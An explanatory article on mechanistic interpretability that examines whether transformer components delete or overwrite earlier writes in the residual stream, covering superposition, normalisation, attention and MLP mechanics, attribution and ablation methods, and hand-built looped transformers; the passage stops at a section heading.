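# Deletion, Overwriting and Memory Management in the Transformer Residual Stream

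## How transformer layers share information by addition

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind most of today's language models. It takes text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs, at each position, a probability for each token that could come next. Between input and output, the network keeps one vector per position, a list of hundreds to tens of thousands of numbers, and its layers can change that vector only by adding other vectors to it. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream.

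Deletion in the residual stream happens when a later part of the network reads a vector that an earlier part added and mostly cancels it by adding roughly its negative. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) suggests that some parts of trained transformers do this, possibly because room in the stream is scarce. This matters in practice for mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what computations a trained network performs, because some of the field's standard measurements rely on a vector staying in the stream once it is added.

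### The update

The stream at a position starts out as the token's embedding, a vector that the model has learned for that token. Each layer then adds to it twice. Attention comes first and brings in information from earlier positions. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, follows and works on each position separately. With x for the stream as it enters the layer:

x' = x + Attn(Norm(x))

x'' = x' + MLP(Norm(x'))

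Norm is a rescaling step, described below. *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this form of the update and treats each attention head and each MLP neuron as a unit that adds its own vector. A "component" is a head, a neuron or a whole MLP layer, and its "write" is the vector it adds at one position.

In these equations, a component can only add to the stream, not set it to a chosen value. To change a 3 to a 5, it has to add 2, which it can do reliably only if its output depends on the 3. After the last layer, the stream at each position is the embedding plus every component's writes at that position. In an example from *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026), layer 3's output is still in the sum at layer 30, but layer 30 receives only the total and cannot retrieve layer 3's contribution separately.

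Take a stream with two dimensions, empty at the start, and leave normalisation out for the moment. Three layers write to it in turn.

| Layer | Write | Stream afterwards | Reading on the first axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 0) | (3, 0) | 3 |
| 2 | (0, 2) | (3, 2) | 3 |
| 3 | (−3, 0) | (0, 2) | 0 |

A component that reads the first axis takes the dot product of the stream with (1, 0), which gives the first coordinate. Layer 2 does not change this reading because its write is perpendicular to the axis. After layer 3, the reading is zero, and the stream is the same as if layers 1 and 3 had written nothing. A later component cannot determine from the stream at that position alone whether those layers wrote anything, though a component that read the stream before layer 3 may already have passed the 3 on.

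### Directions, and more of them than dimensions

The example keeps its information on the coordinate axes only to make the arithmetic easy. Components read and write the stream through matrices of learned weights, so one could rotate the whole stream, rotate the matrices to match, and have the same model. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) applied such a rotation to a model of 200 million parameters whose normalisation favoured no axis. The change in its test loss was tiny compared with the baseline of about 3.02. They also trained models with random rotations between the stream and the layers, and these performed as well as the ordinary one. The axes still have some significance in practice, since 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer reached unusually large values. The researchers tentatively attributed this to the training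 algorithm, Adam, which adjusts weights coordinate by coordinate.

Directions in the stream carry information. To read a direction u, a component takes the dot product u · x with the stream vector x, multiplying the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adding up the results. Any part of x at right angles to u adds nothing to the total. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes a circuit installed by hand, in which an attention head fires on a chosen token and writes a randomly drawn direction. An MLP neuron in a later layer reads that direction and writes in favour of a target token. The direction had no prior meaning and connects the two components only because both use it. In the 768-dimensional stream, a random direction had about 0.48 of its length inside the space that the model was using, but this overlap did the model little harm.

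This kind of overlap may be normal. A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another, but *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the hypothesis that models represent more features (recognisable properties of the text) than they have dimensions. This is called superposition, and it causes features to interfere with one another.

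A two-dimensional example shows how superposition causes features to interfere. If three directions lie in a plane at 120 degrees to one another, a write of length 2 along the first gives a reading of 2 there and −1 on each of the others. A component that ignores negative readings is unaffected by this interference. But if a second feature is present at the same strength, the readings on both fall from 2 to 1. Superposition is therefore useful when features are rare and seldom occur together. Ferrando and colleagues cite toy models from 2022 in which superposition appeared once features were made rare, and evidence from 2023 that it occurs in the early layers of a real language model.

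### What normalisation does to length

Before a component reads the stream, Norm rescales a copy of it. The simpler of the two common versions, RMSNorm, divides the vector by the root mean square of its coordinates:

RMS(x) = √((x₁² + … + x_d²) / d)

The result always has length √d, apart from learned scale factors. The older version, LayerNorm, first subtracts the mean of the coordinates and can add a learned offset at the end. Both versions change only a copy of the stream, so the stream itself keeps its length. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this "pre-norm" design, now standard, with the original transformer, which normalised the sum after each addition and was less stable in training.

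Doubling every number in the stream therefore changes nothing that a component reads. The size of a write matters only relative to everything else in the sum. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) concludes that a model has to express differences in function mainly through direction. Because the raw length of the state grows with depth, *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) keeps only the direction of each state when it compares layers.

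In the two-dimensional example, normalisation scales every state to length √2, about 1.41. The reading on the first axis is then 1.41 after layer 1, 1.18 after layer 2 and 0 after layer 3. The reading fell after layer 2 even though that layer subtracted nothing from the first axis.

### Attention heads: where to look and what to copy

An attention layer consists of several heads that run in parallel, and each adds its own output to the residual stream. One set of weights in a head determines which positions it reads from, and a separate set determines what information it writes.

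The first job is to settle where to look. For the position i at which it will write, the head computes a score for i itself and for every earlier position j, using the streams at both places. A function called softmax then turns the scores into positive weights a_ij that sum to one. The second job is to settle what to copy. The head multiplies the stream at each position j by a fixed matrix, W_OV, and adds up the results in proportion to the weights:

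write at i = Σ_j a_ij W_OV x_j

Here x_j is the normalised stream at position j. The OV matrix is the product of two smaller matrices, W_O W_V. The value matrix W_V maps x_j to a short vector, often of 64 or 128 numbers, and the head's output matrix W_O maps that back to full width. One head can therefore read from and write to only a small part of the stream.

Researchers can inspect an OV matrix without running any text through the model. Suppose a direction v satisfies W_OV v = λv, where λ is an eigenvalue. Whenever the head reads v at a position it attends to, it writes v multiplied by λ, which copies v if λ is positive and reverses it if λ is negative. If λ is negative and the head is attending to its own position, it subtracts a multiple of v from the same stream it read.

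Elhage and colleagues applied the eigenvalue test to a small model with one attention layer and no MLPs, extending the OV matrix to map input tokens to output scores. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads were copying. They treated positive eigenvalues as strong evidence of copying but not proof, because eigenvectors need not be orthogonal, and a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still lower the score of some token it receives.

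### MLP neurons

A plain MLP neuron has an input weight w_in, an activation function g and an output weight w_out. The two weights are vectors as wide as the stream. The neuron takes the dot product of its input weight with the normalised stream, passes the number through g, and writes its output weight multiplied by the result:

write = g(w_in · x) w_out

A common choice for the activation function g is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The layer's output is the sum of its neurons' outputs. A layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Many recent models use gated neurons, which have a second set of input weights that controls how much of the signal passes through.

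One such neuron, with input weight (1, 0), output weight (−1, 0) and ReLU, could do what layer 3 does in the example. Still without normalisation, it reads 3 and writes (−3, 0). If the first axis had held −3, ReLU would have returned zero and the value would have stayed. A second neuron with the signs of both weights reversed would handle that case.

Yang and colleagues, who collect ways of programming a transformer's weights by hand, generalize this pair. They add one pair for each dimension of the stream, so that the MLP writes exactly −x on top of its ordinary output. The −x cancels the input, so the layer replaces its input instead of adding to it. The architecture therefore permits deletion, but it is still an open question how far training produces it.

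However, the recipe uses 2d neurons, half of a typical MLP layer. It also leaves out normalisation, which removes the stream's length from a neuron's input. The neuron needs that length to write a negative of the right size, so cancellation in a trained model is probably approximate. People who design transformers by hand usually avoid the problem when they have dimensions to spare, by having each layer write only to coordinates that still hold zero, so that nothing needs removing.

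### From the stream to a prediction

After the last layer, the model normalises the stream and multiplies it by its output matrix, also called the unembedding. This matrix holds one vector u_w for each token w in the vocabulary, and the dot product of u_w with the normalised stream is that token's score, or logit. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Only differences between logits matter, because adding the same number to all of them leaves every probability unchanged.

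The final stream is a sum, so each logit is also a sum if we treat the final normalisation as a fixed scaling. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) writes the logit as the sum of contributions from all attention layers, all MLPs and the original embedding. Direct logit attribution (DLA) computes one term of that sum, the dot product of one component's write with the token's output vector u_w. If u_w is (1, 0), the three layers in the example receive attributions of 3, 0 and −3, and the logit is 0.

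*Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes DLA as a measure of direct effect, so it omits any effect a write has through later components. DLA also assumes that the write survives to the end, and *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) shows that DLA can mislead when a later component has erased the write.

### Interventions and probes

Researchers measure a component's total effect, both directly and through later components, by replacing its output and rerunning the rest of the model. Zero ablation replaces the output with a vector of zeros, mean ablation with the component's average output over many texts, and resample ablation with its output on one other text. Ferrando and colleagues warn that zeros can push a model into states that don't occur in normal use, so that part of the damage comes from the unusual state itself.

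Suppose layer 3 in the two-dimensional example is the ReLU neuron just described, and we zero-ablate layer 1. The neuron now reads 0 and writes nothing, and the final stream is still (0, 2). Ablating a layer can therefore leave the final stream unchanged even if that layer made a large write.

Activation patching compares two runs of a model, usually a "clean" run on a text where the model shows the behaviour of interest and a "corrupted" run on an altered text where it does not. The experimenter copies one component's output from the clean run into the corrupted run and measures how much of the behaviour returns. Sun and colleagues caution that a component that restores much of the behaviour may only collect or amplify information that earlier components supplied.

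A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on recorded streams, without changing the model's computation, to predict some property of the text, such as whether a sentence is positive or negative in tone. Training yields a direction u and a threshold for u · x. The probe's accuracy on new texts indicates whether the property can be read off the stream at that layer, but not whether any component of the model reads it.

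## What counts as deletion, and what only resembles it

If a probe works at one layer and fails at a later one, the model may have removed information from the stream. Other processes can cause the same result, and researchers need different experiments to tell them apart.

### Write, read, remove

In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Jett Janiak and colleagues define erasure in three steps. A component adds its output to the stream. Later components read that output and use it. Then an erasing component reads it as well and writes its negative. To measure the removal, the researchers use the projection ratio, the share of a vector b that is present in a vector a:

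PR(a, b) = (a · b) / ‖b‖²

If b is the early write and a is the stream, the ratio is about 1 just after the write and falls towards 0 as other components cancel the write. If a is instead the output of a later component, a ratio of −1 means this component removes the whole write by itself. In the two-dimensional example, layer 1 writes (3, 0). The ratio is 1 for the stream after layer 2, 0 for the stream after layer 3, and −1 for layer 3's write. Janiak and colleagues found this pattern for one attention head in a four-layer model but did not establish what other components used the head's output for.

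The 2023 version of the same work includes a further step, in which the model reuses the cleared direction. Either later components write something else there, or the output matrix reads it. The researchers left this step to future work. Without evidence of reuse, the findings support deletion but not memory management, because a component could cancel a write completely even in a model with space to spare.

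### When a write is still present

Elhage and colleagues wrote in 2021 that information, once added, persists in its part of the stream unless another layer actively deletes it. Whether this is true depends on what "persists" means. In one sense every write persists, because the stream at any layer is the sum of all earlier contributions, each with weight 1, as John Hewitt writes it in his note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*. After layer 3 of the example, the stream is (3, 0) + (0, 2) + (−3, 0), and layer 1's write is still the first term.

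Hewitt argues that this kind of linearity is of little use to researchers. It holds even for a network without residual connections, whose current state is also a weighted sum of all its layers' outputs, with weight 1 on the latest and 0 on the rest. The sum also describes only the run that produced it. If an experimenter adds a vector v at some layer, the later layers respond non-linearly, mainly through their MLPs and normalisation, so the final stream is not the old sum plus v. Researchers therefore have to remove a write and rerun the later layers to find out what the model would have done without it.

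"Still present" therefore has to refer to the total. Under a geometric definition, a write is present to the extent that the total extends along it, which the projection ratio measures. Under a definition by recovery, it is present if a reader who has only the total can work out what the write was. These definitions can give different answers. Suppose a head writes either 3 or −3 on an axis, and an unrelated component then adds a random number between −100 and 100 to the same axis. The projection ratio still averages 1, but a reader can hardly tell which value the head wrote. Conversely, the ratio may be 0 only because the model has moved the value to another direction, as Janiak and colleagues acknowledge in the 2023 version of their work.

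### Six processes and what each predicts

In deletion, a component's negative write scales with the write v that it cancels. If an experimenter doubles v in the component's input, the component should subtract about twice as much.

Overwriting replaces the old value along a direction with a new one. When a component overwrites a 3 with a 5, it adds 2, so its net write points the same way as the original write and a search for opposing writes would miss it. Changing the old value shows whether the component is overwriting. If the old value is 4, a component that overwrites adds 1 and the result is still 5, whereas a component that always adds 2 would produce 6.

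Suppression lowers the score, or logit, of a token that the model is on course to predict. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2023) describes an attention head in the language model GPT-2 Small that does this. When earlier components predict a token that already occurs in the text, the head attends back to that occurrence and lowers the token's score. After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier layers favour a second "love", and lowering its score makes "war" more likely. Suppression only has to oppose one token's output vector. If the earlier write was (3, 2) and the output vector is (1, 0), a component can remove the token's score by adding (−3, 0), which leaves (0, 2) in the stream.

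Calibration matches a model's confidence to how often it is right, so researchers can measure it only over many predictions. A component can calibrate the model without opposing any particular write to the residual stream. For example, it can add a long vector along a direction that the output matrix ignores, which causes the final normalisation to shrink all the logits together. This lowers the model's confidence but keeps the tokens in the same order, whereas suppression can reorder them.

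McDougall and colleagues found that the attention head they studied in GPT-2 Small both suppresses naive copying and makes the model less overconfident. They could not say whether the head formed to reduce overconfidence or whether that is a side effect of suppressing copying. They suggest examining versions of a model saved during training. If the head forms to reduce overconfidence, it should help most on texts where the model gives a wrong token a very high probability, whereas if it forms to suppress copying, it should appear at about the same time as copying does.

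Dilution happens without any component responding to the write. The write stays in the raw stream in full, but its share falls as the stream's norm grows with depth, which Ferrando and colleagues report for several models. Normalisation then shrinks all old writes by the same factor and leaves their raw projection ratios unchanged, whereas a component that deletes one write lowers that write's raw ratio.

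Self-repair is a difference between a normal run and one in which an experimenter ablates a component. In the ablated run, later components change and partly offset the damage. Deletion can look the same in this experiment. In the two-dimensional example, ablating layer 1 left the final stream unchanged because layer 3 no longer had anything to cancel.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that a single ablation cannot distinguish a component that switches on after the damage from one that was pushing the other way all along. They vary the upstream signal in steps. At λ = 1 it has its normal value, at λ = 0 it no longer favours either answer, and at λ = −1 it has the value from a text with the opposite answer. They then fit a line to a later component's contribution to the correct answer:

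E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part of the contribution that does not depend on the signal, and γ is the part that does. If a component only switched on after damage, its contribution would stay flat near λ = 1, the intact model, and change once enough of the signal had gone. A counterweight has a negative γ, and its line continues straight through λ = 1. Most of the components Ahmad and colleagues tested fitted a line. However, E measures an effect on the answer, so a negative γ does not by itself show that the component cancels the upstream vector.

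### Five conditions for memory management

A claim of memory management needs evidence that a component opposes an earlier write, that it does so because of that write, and that it acts after the model has used the write. The removal must also erase information, not only shorten the vector, and the model must benefit from the freed space.

Opposition is the easiest to measure, but it needs a baseline. The cosine of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. For random vectors in 4,096 dimensions, it averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1/64, so a cosine of −0.1 is about six standard deviations below the mean. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, use this baseline for successive layers of Llama 3.1 8B. They also use a stricter one, drawing the two vectors independently from the layers' real outputs, which may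 favour certain directions. By that baseline, a typical case of opposition is only about three standard deviations below the mean.

To test dependence, an experimenter removes the write from the later component's input and changes nothing else. Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026), in *Closed Gates Leak*, turn this test into an exact calculation. Let v be the earlier write, v̂ the vector of length 1 in the same direction, and m(x) what the later MLP writes when it receives the stream x:

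C = v̂ · m(x − v) / ‖v‖

D = v̂ · (m(x − v) − m(x)) / ‖v‖

C, called co-writing, is what the MLP writes along v even when v is absent. D, the damping, is how much less it writes along v because v is present. The MLP's total output along v is C − D, in units of v's length. For layer 3 in the example, C is 0 and D is 1. For the component that changes 3 to 5, C is 5/3 and D is 1. Its net write is positive, at 2/3, but it still removes the old value because D is 1.

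A component can depend on a write without targeting it, for example if it shrinks everything it reads. Dam and Gopalakrishnan checked for this by measuring how strongly an MLP damped the same layer's write from another token. In all ten of their models with gated MLPs, the MLP damped that write slightly more than the token's own.

The timing of a deletion depends on when other components need the write. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) describes a test on a two-layer transformer that sorts numbers. The test subtracts the first attention layer's output from the stream as soon as the first MLP has read it, then checks whether the model still sorts correctly. If it does, nothing after that point needs that output. Patrawala and colleagues find the timing of their effect puzzling because most of the opposition to a write comes from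 the next layer. That leaves only one layer to use the write before the model reverses it, although any later layer could have removed it.

Deletion requires losing information, so dilution does not count, because rescaling would restore the reading. Moving the value elsewhere does not count either. Deletion may still leave traces in later results that were computed from the value. If a component reads a stored 3 and a stored 4 and writes 7, a reader can still infer something about the two numbers after the model deletes them. A write counts as deleted if the stream retains no more information about it than those later results do.

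Of the conditions for deletion, a benefit from the freed space is the hardest to establish in a trained model, but it is easy to see in a model designed by hand. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) studies universal transformers, which apply the same layers repeatedly. A value left over from one pass can interfere with the next, so the construction resets intermediate values to 0 after use.

In a trained model, one could block the removal and see whether later components that use the same directions make more errors. Worse predictions alone would not show that the leftover write interferes with those components, because it might affect the logits directly.

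### Hard cases

Suppose layer 3 adds (−3, 0) regardless of its input. On a text where layer 1 writes (3, 0), the stream looks exactly as it would after deletion, but the two writes cancel by coincidence. Removing layer 1's write from layer 3's input doesn't change what layer 3 adds, so C is −1 and D is 0.

Suppose layer 1 writes (3, 0) on every text, and layer 3 reads this vector and cancels it. Layer 3's write opposes layer 1's and depends on it, but no information is lost, because a vector that never varies carries none. The cancellation may still help the model. If the stream also contains (0, 2), removing the constant vector raises the normalised reading on the second axis from 0.78 to 1.41.

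This possibility complicates real measurements. When Janiak and colleagues replaced their head's input with unrelated text, its apparent contribution to the logits stayed the same. They thought the head resembled one that carries positional information, which would vary between positions even if the text made no difference. Dam and Gopalakrishnan found that each layer's output has a part that all tokens share. In two of their models, subtracting this part first changes whether successive layers oppose or reinforce each other on average.

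A model may also remove a guess because it is wrong. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer proposes several features and the next rejects those that do not fit, though they did not test this explanation. At "202" in "1,808,202", a layer might write features for "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next layer might keep only "million". Removing the other two would be deletion but not memory management, which would also remove a correct value once it was no longer needed. Researchers could test this explanation by comparing texts where a guess is right with texts where the same guess is wrong. Elhage and colleagues had already noted that the mechanisms they proposed might delete information only in some cases.

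If a component adds (−3, 3) to a residual stream of (3, 0), the result is (0, 3). The old write's projection ratio falls to 0 and a probe fixed to the first axis stops working, but a later component that reads the second axis can still recover the full value of 3. The addition has moved the value from the first axis to the second, which frees no space in the stream overall.

Finally, a component in the last layer may cancel an earlier write. If the last MLP does this, no later component can use the freed space, because only the final normalisation and the output matrix read the stream after it. Under the 2023 version of Janiak and colleagues' definition, this would still be clean-up if the output matrix reads the cleared direction. But the benefit would then be a better prediction, so "suppression" or "calibration" would be a more accurate term. If the last attention layer cancels the write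 instead, the MLP after it can still use the freed space.

Memory management has to meet all five conditions. The six processes meet them as follows:

| Process | Opposes an earlier write | Depends on that write | Follows its use | Loses information | Benefits from freed room |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Yes | Yes | Not necessarily | Unless the write is constant or a copy remains | Not necessarily |
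| Overwriting | Yes, but the new value can hide it | Yes | Not necessarily | About the old value, unless a copy remains | Reuses the room, but may not need it |
| Suppression | Along one token's output vector | On the prediction it helps to form | No, the output matrix has yet to read it | In part | No |
| Dilution | No | No | Unrelated to use | No | No |
| Calibration | Not necessarily | Not necessarily | No | Not necessarily | No |
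| Self-repair | Only if it comes from deletion or a counterweight | Responds to its loss | Unrelated to use | No | No |

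## The argument from limited room in the stream

Elhage and colleagues suggested memory management because they expected components to compete for room in the stream. With its unstated steps filled in, their argument has four premises:

1. The components of a transformer compute far more values than the stream has dimensions.
2. A write stays in the stream unless a later component removes it.
3. Writes that no later component needs interfere with the writes still in use.
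4. Training lowers the model's prediction error, so it favours components that remove these leftovers.

Only the first two are in the original text, where Elhage and colleagues expect the stream's bandwidth to be "in very high demand". Nelson Elhage's evidence of neurons that clear the stream helped shape their picture of it as a communication channel, so the argument at least partly explained something they had already seen. In 2023, Janiak and colleagues described the link to bandwidth as speculation.

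### Counting dimensions in GPT-2 Small

GPT-2 Small has 12 layers and a stream of 768 dimensions. Each layer has 3,072 MLP neurons and 12 attention heads of 64 dimensions each.

| | Per layer | In 12 layers | Multiple of the stream's width |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP neurons | 3,072 | 36,864 | 48 |
| Head dimensions | 768 | 9,216 | 12 |
| Total | 3,840 | 46,080 | 60 |

Halfway through the model, components with a combined 30 times as many dimensions as the stream have already written to it, and as many again have yet to read it. Elhage and colleagues give the example of layer 25 in a 50-layer transformer, where the layers before it have 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and so do the layers after it. This ratio depends on depth, not width, because a wider model usually has proportionally more neurons per layer.

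The first premise is therefore true of almost any large transformer, but the count is a poor measure of how much room is needed. A neuron that outputs zero takes up no room, and many neurons may write in the same direction. Elhage and colleagues also found that the token embeddings and the output matrix mostly use a relatively small fraction of the dimensions, which leaves most of the stream free for the layers in between.

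### How much noise deletion would remove

The third premise depends on how much a leftover write disturbs other readings, which we can estimate with a simple model. Suppose k features are active at one position, and each is a random unit vector in a d-dimensional stream. A component reads the stream along one feature's direction u. If that feature is active, it contributes 1 to the reading. Every other active feature contributes its dot product with u, which is positive or negative by chance.

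The squared coordinates of a unit vector add up to 1. For a random vector, the squared dot product with any fixed direction therefore averages 1/d. The contributions are independent, so their variances add up to about k/d, and the typical size of the noise is the square root of that:

noise ≈ √(k/d)

At d = 768, one other feature typically shifts the reading by 0.04, and 50 features together shift it by 0.26. If the model deletes 25 of those features once it no longer needs them, the shift falls to 0.18. Doubling the width of the stream to 1,536 dimensions would have the same effect.

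The gain looks larger when a component detects whether a feature is present. Suppose it counts a feature as present when the reading is above 0.5, and the noise is normally distributed. An absent feature then passes the threshold about 2.5% of the time with 50 active features and 0.3% of the time with 25. If the model has 10,000 features, deletion reduces the number of false positives at that position from about 250 to 28.

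Normalisation leaves this comparison unchanged. The sum of k such vectors has a length of about √k, and RMSNorm rescales it to √d. The noise is then always about 1, while a feature that is present gives a reading of √(d/k), which is 3.9 with 50 active features and 5.5 with 25.

These figures assume that all features have the same strength, that their directions are random and that half of them are leftovers. Training could reduce the noise by putting features that often occur together at right angles to each other. The figures also assume perfect deletion, but this matters little because noise variance depends on squared length. A component that removes 80% of a leftover's length removes 96% of its variance, and the noise in the example would still round to 0.18.

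### Sparse activity and selective reading

In the formula, noise depends on how many features are active at one position, not on how many the model can represent. With 10 active features instead of 50, the noise is 0.11, and fewer than one absent feature in 100,000 reads above 0.5. Deletion would then have almost no benefit, even if the model's components compute 60 times as many values as the stream has dimensions.

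Theories of superposition usually assume this kind of sparsity. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) require the number of features active on any input to be much smaller than the number of dimensions. They also say it was still open whether a significant fraction of the features in real networks are sparse. Without a measurement of k, the noise estimate cannot show how much deletion would help a trained model.

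Components may also be unaffected by leftover writes because they do not read them. Elhage and colleagues multiply the output weights of one layer by the input weights of a later one to get "virtual weights", which describe how much the later layer reads of what the earlier one wrote. Where the product is zero, a leftover write can affect what the later layer reads only through normalisation.

If the 25 leftovers always lie along the same 25 directions, a component can read along a direction at right angles to all of them. At d = 768, it loses less than 2% of its signal by doing so, and the noise is 0.18, the same as after deletion. This fails if the leftovers can be any 25 of 10,000 features, because no direction in 768 dimensions is at right angles to 10,000 random vectors. Ignoring a direction also does not free it for new values, since a component that reads the new value there would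 read the old one too.

### What the deletion itself costs

Training favours deletion only if it helps the model more than using the same weights for something else would. Clearing the whole stream once with Yang and colleagues' method would take 1,536 neurons in GPT-2 Small, or one in 24 of the model's neurons, and would remove wanted features along with unwanted ones.

Removing only the leftovers is harder, because the components that delete them read the stream through the same noise as every other component. In the example with 50 active features, 25 of them leftovers, suppose any of 10,000 features might need deleting, and one neuron per feature subtracts a unit vector whenever its reading exceeds 0.5. These neurons would remove nearly all the leftovers but also subtract about 250 features that were never there, leaving the stream much noisier.

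A threshold of 0.9 works better: the neurons remove about 16 of the 25 leftovers and wrongly subtract about two absent features, so the noise falls from 0.26 to 0.22. This achieves roughly half the benefit of perfect deletion but requires 10,000 neurons, more than three times as many as a layer of GPT-2 Small contains. A trained model might need fewer if neurons shared the work, though sharing adds further interference.

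An attention head could instead clear a whole subspace of up to 64 dimensions without recognising any particular feature. If the features lie in random directions, this does not help, because the head removes the same share of every feature and leaves later components fewer dimensions in which to tell them apart. Clearing a subspace works when the leftovers are concentrated in it, but then later components could avoid reading that subspace. The case for this kind of deletion is therefore strongest when later components need to write new values to the same directions.

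### Hand-built transformers that reuse memory

People who program transformers by hand face the same choice between using more space and clearing space they have already used. If each layer writes only to empty coordinates, the values don't interfere, but the width has to grow with the number of values. When width is a concern, Yang and colleagues suggest replacing orthogonal vectors, which need one dimension per category, with almost orthogonal ones. This saves space without deleting anything, but introduces a little interference.

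Deletion becomes necessary when a computation has more steps than the stream has room for. In *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers*, Giannou, Rajput and colleagues (2023) designed a transformer whose output becomes its next input, so the same layers run repeatedly. Some positions hold the program, others its data, and a few serve as a scratchpad for the current step. Each instruction subtracts one stored number from another, replaces the second number with the result, and jumps to a different instruction if the result is zero or negative. A computer with only this instruction can run any program, given enough memory.

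Before it can do the subtraction, the transformer has to fetch each number. Suppose the scratchpad holds an old 3 and the next number in memory is 5:

1. An attention head divides its attention equally between the two positions and writes their average, 4, to a temporary coordinate.
2. The MLP doubles the difference between the average and the old value, 2 × (4 − 3) = 2, and adds it to the scratchpad, which now holds 5.
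3. The MLP also adds −4 to the temporary coordinate, which returns to 0.

The second step is overwriting and the third is deletion. If the MLP skipped the deletion, the next fetch would leave the wrong value in the scratchpad. To replace the 5 with a 7, the head would add their average, 6, to the leftover 4 and produce 10. The MLP would then add 2 × (10 − 5) = 10 to the scratchpad, leaving 15 there instead of 7. In this design, removing the temporary value meets all five conditions for memory management.

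The whole machine needs nine layers and two heads. Its width grows with the number of bits in each integer and with the logarithm of the input's length, but not with the number of steps the program takes. The universal transformers mentioned earlier reset their intermediate values for the same reason.

An ordinary language model has less need to reuse memory, because it runs each layer only once for every token. GPT-2 Small can make at most 12 rounds of writes at a position, however long the text. The looped design also leaves out normalisation and keeps its temporary values on separate coordinates, so the MLP can cancel them exactly. Giannou and colleagues caution that the way they construct weights is unrelated to how real language models learn theirs.

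### Removing noise without removing writes

Computation in superposition creates another need for clean-up. Even if every feature in the stream is useful, each reading contains a small error, and a component that computes with these readings passes the error on. Hänni and colleagues studied this in networks that evaluate logical circuits, where each feature is either 0 or 1. They call a feature linearly represented with interference ε if some reading direction recovers its value to within ε on every input.

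One layer can compute the logical AND of many pairs of features in superposition, but stacking such layers may make the error grow exponentially. Hänni and colleagues therefore put an "error correction" layer between consecutive computing layers to reduce the interference in the features. This doubles the depth but lets a network of width d emulate circuits of width up to about d^1.5, ignoring logarithmic factors. Those factors may be large at the width of a real model, so the result does not give a usable number of features for GPT-2 Small.

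*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) contains a similar construction that uses thresholds. If every value that should be 1 comes out at 3/4 or more, and every value that should be 0 comes out at 1/4 or less, a threshold restores exact ones and zeros before the next layer, so the error does not accumulate with depth. A stream with 50 random features in 768 dimensions would be too noisy for this, because about one in six absent features would give a reading above 1/4.

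These results support the idea that a deep network has to control interference, but they don't show that it needs deletion to do so. The networks that Hänni and colleagues analyse have no residual stream. Each layer's output replaces its input, so the noise disappears when the layer writes out a clean version of the features.

In a transformer, the noisy version would remain in the sum. Suppose a feature has a value of 1.2 when it should be 1. To correct it exactly, a layer would have to write −0.2, which cancels only the error. Alternatively, the layer could add a clean copy with value 1 without subtracting anything. The value would then be 2.2 when it should be 2, and the relative error would fall from 20% to 10%.

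Hänni and colleagues cite one piece of evidence for error correction in a trained model, which they consider weak. In a 2023 experiment on GPT-2 Small, researchers made small changes to the model's internal state and found plateaus where its output barely changed. This result does not distinguish between subtracting the error and adding a clean copy, since both would make the output less sensitive to small changes.

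Their theory also makes it harder to tell which writes are leftovers. They prove that a sufficiently wide MLP layer with random weights represents the AND of every pair of its input features without any training. A trained layer may likewise produce many combinations that a probe can detect but no later component uses. These by-products add noise as soon as the layer writes them, so a component that removed them would be reducing noise rather than clearing information that had already been used.

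### A coin that stops mattering

Attention makes deletion less risky, because a later head can copy a fact back from an earlier position whose stream still holds it. For the same reason, deletion may free less room than expected. If heads keep copying the fact back even when the model doesn't need it, a component has to delete it repeatedly.

A small experiment in *toy transformers may represent belief state geometry* bears on both possibilities. The experimenter trained toy transformers to predict tokens from a hidden Markov model, a random process whose unseen state determines how likely each token is. The outcome of a "coin" affected that state for a while and then became irrelevant. If training favours removing useless information, the outcome should disappear from the stream once it stops mattering.

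The coin's outcome stayed in the stream long after it stopped mattering. To check that the model no longer used it, the experimenter found the difference between the average streams for the two outcomes and removed that direction. The model predicted just as accurately as before. Doing the same while the coin still mattered sharply increased the prediction error, so the method did remove information that the model could use. The old outcome was therefore a true leftover, and it did no measurable harm, contrary to the third premise.

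The experimenter then trained models with narrower streams, expecting them to drop the coin. Narrowing alone did not make them drop it, probably because the tokens that revealed the coin were still in the text and attention could recompute the outcome. The models began to lose coins only when the experimenter combined narrow streams with many coins, spread over six successive periods. Narrower models then lost the oldest coins first. Age mattered as well as irrelevance, since more recent coins that were also irrelevant tended to survive.

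This somewhat supports the link between limited room and forgetting, but the write-up has no stream widths or accuracy figures, so it is unclear how narrow the models had to be. The experiment also does not identify a component that removes information. Information about an earlier coin reaches a new position only if attention copies it there, so a narrow model could lose an old coin by no longer copying it. The experimenter proposes repeating the test with state-space models, which carry a running state forward and cannot look back at the text to recover what they have dropped.

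## Attention heads that remove an earlier head's output

Elhage and colleagues based their 2021 suggestion partly on attention heads that they thought might delete information from the residual stream. These heads, found in unreleased models, had large negative eigenvalues in their OV matrix and attended mainly to their own position. In 2023, Janiak and colleagues traced one attention head's output through a small language model and found that six later heads cancel most of it. This is still the best-documented example of attention heads removing another head's output.

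### What a negative eigenvalue does

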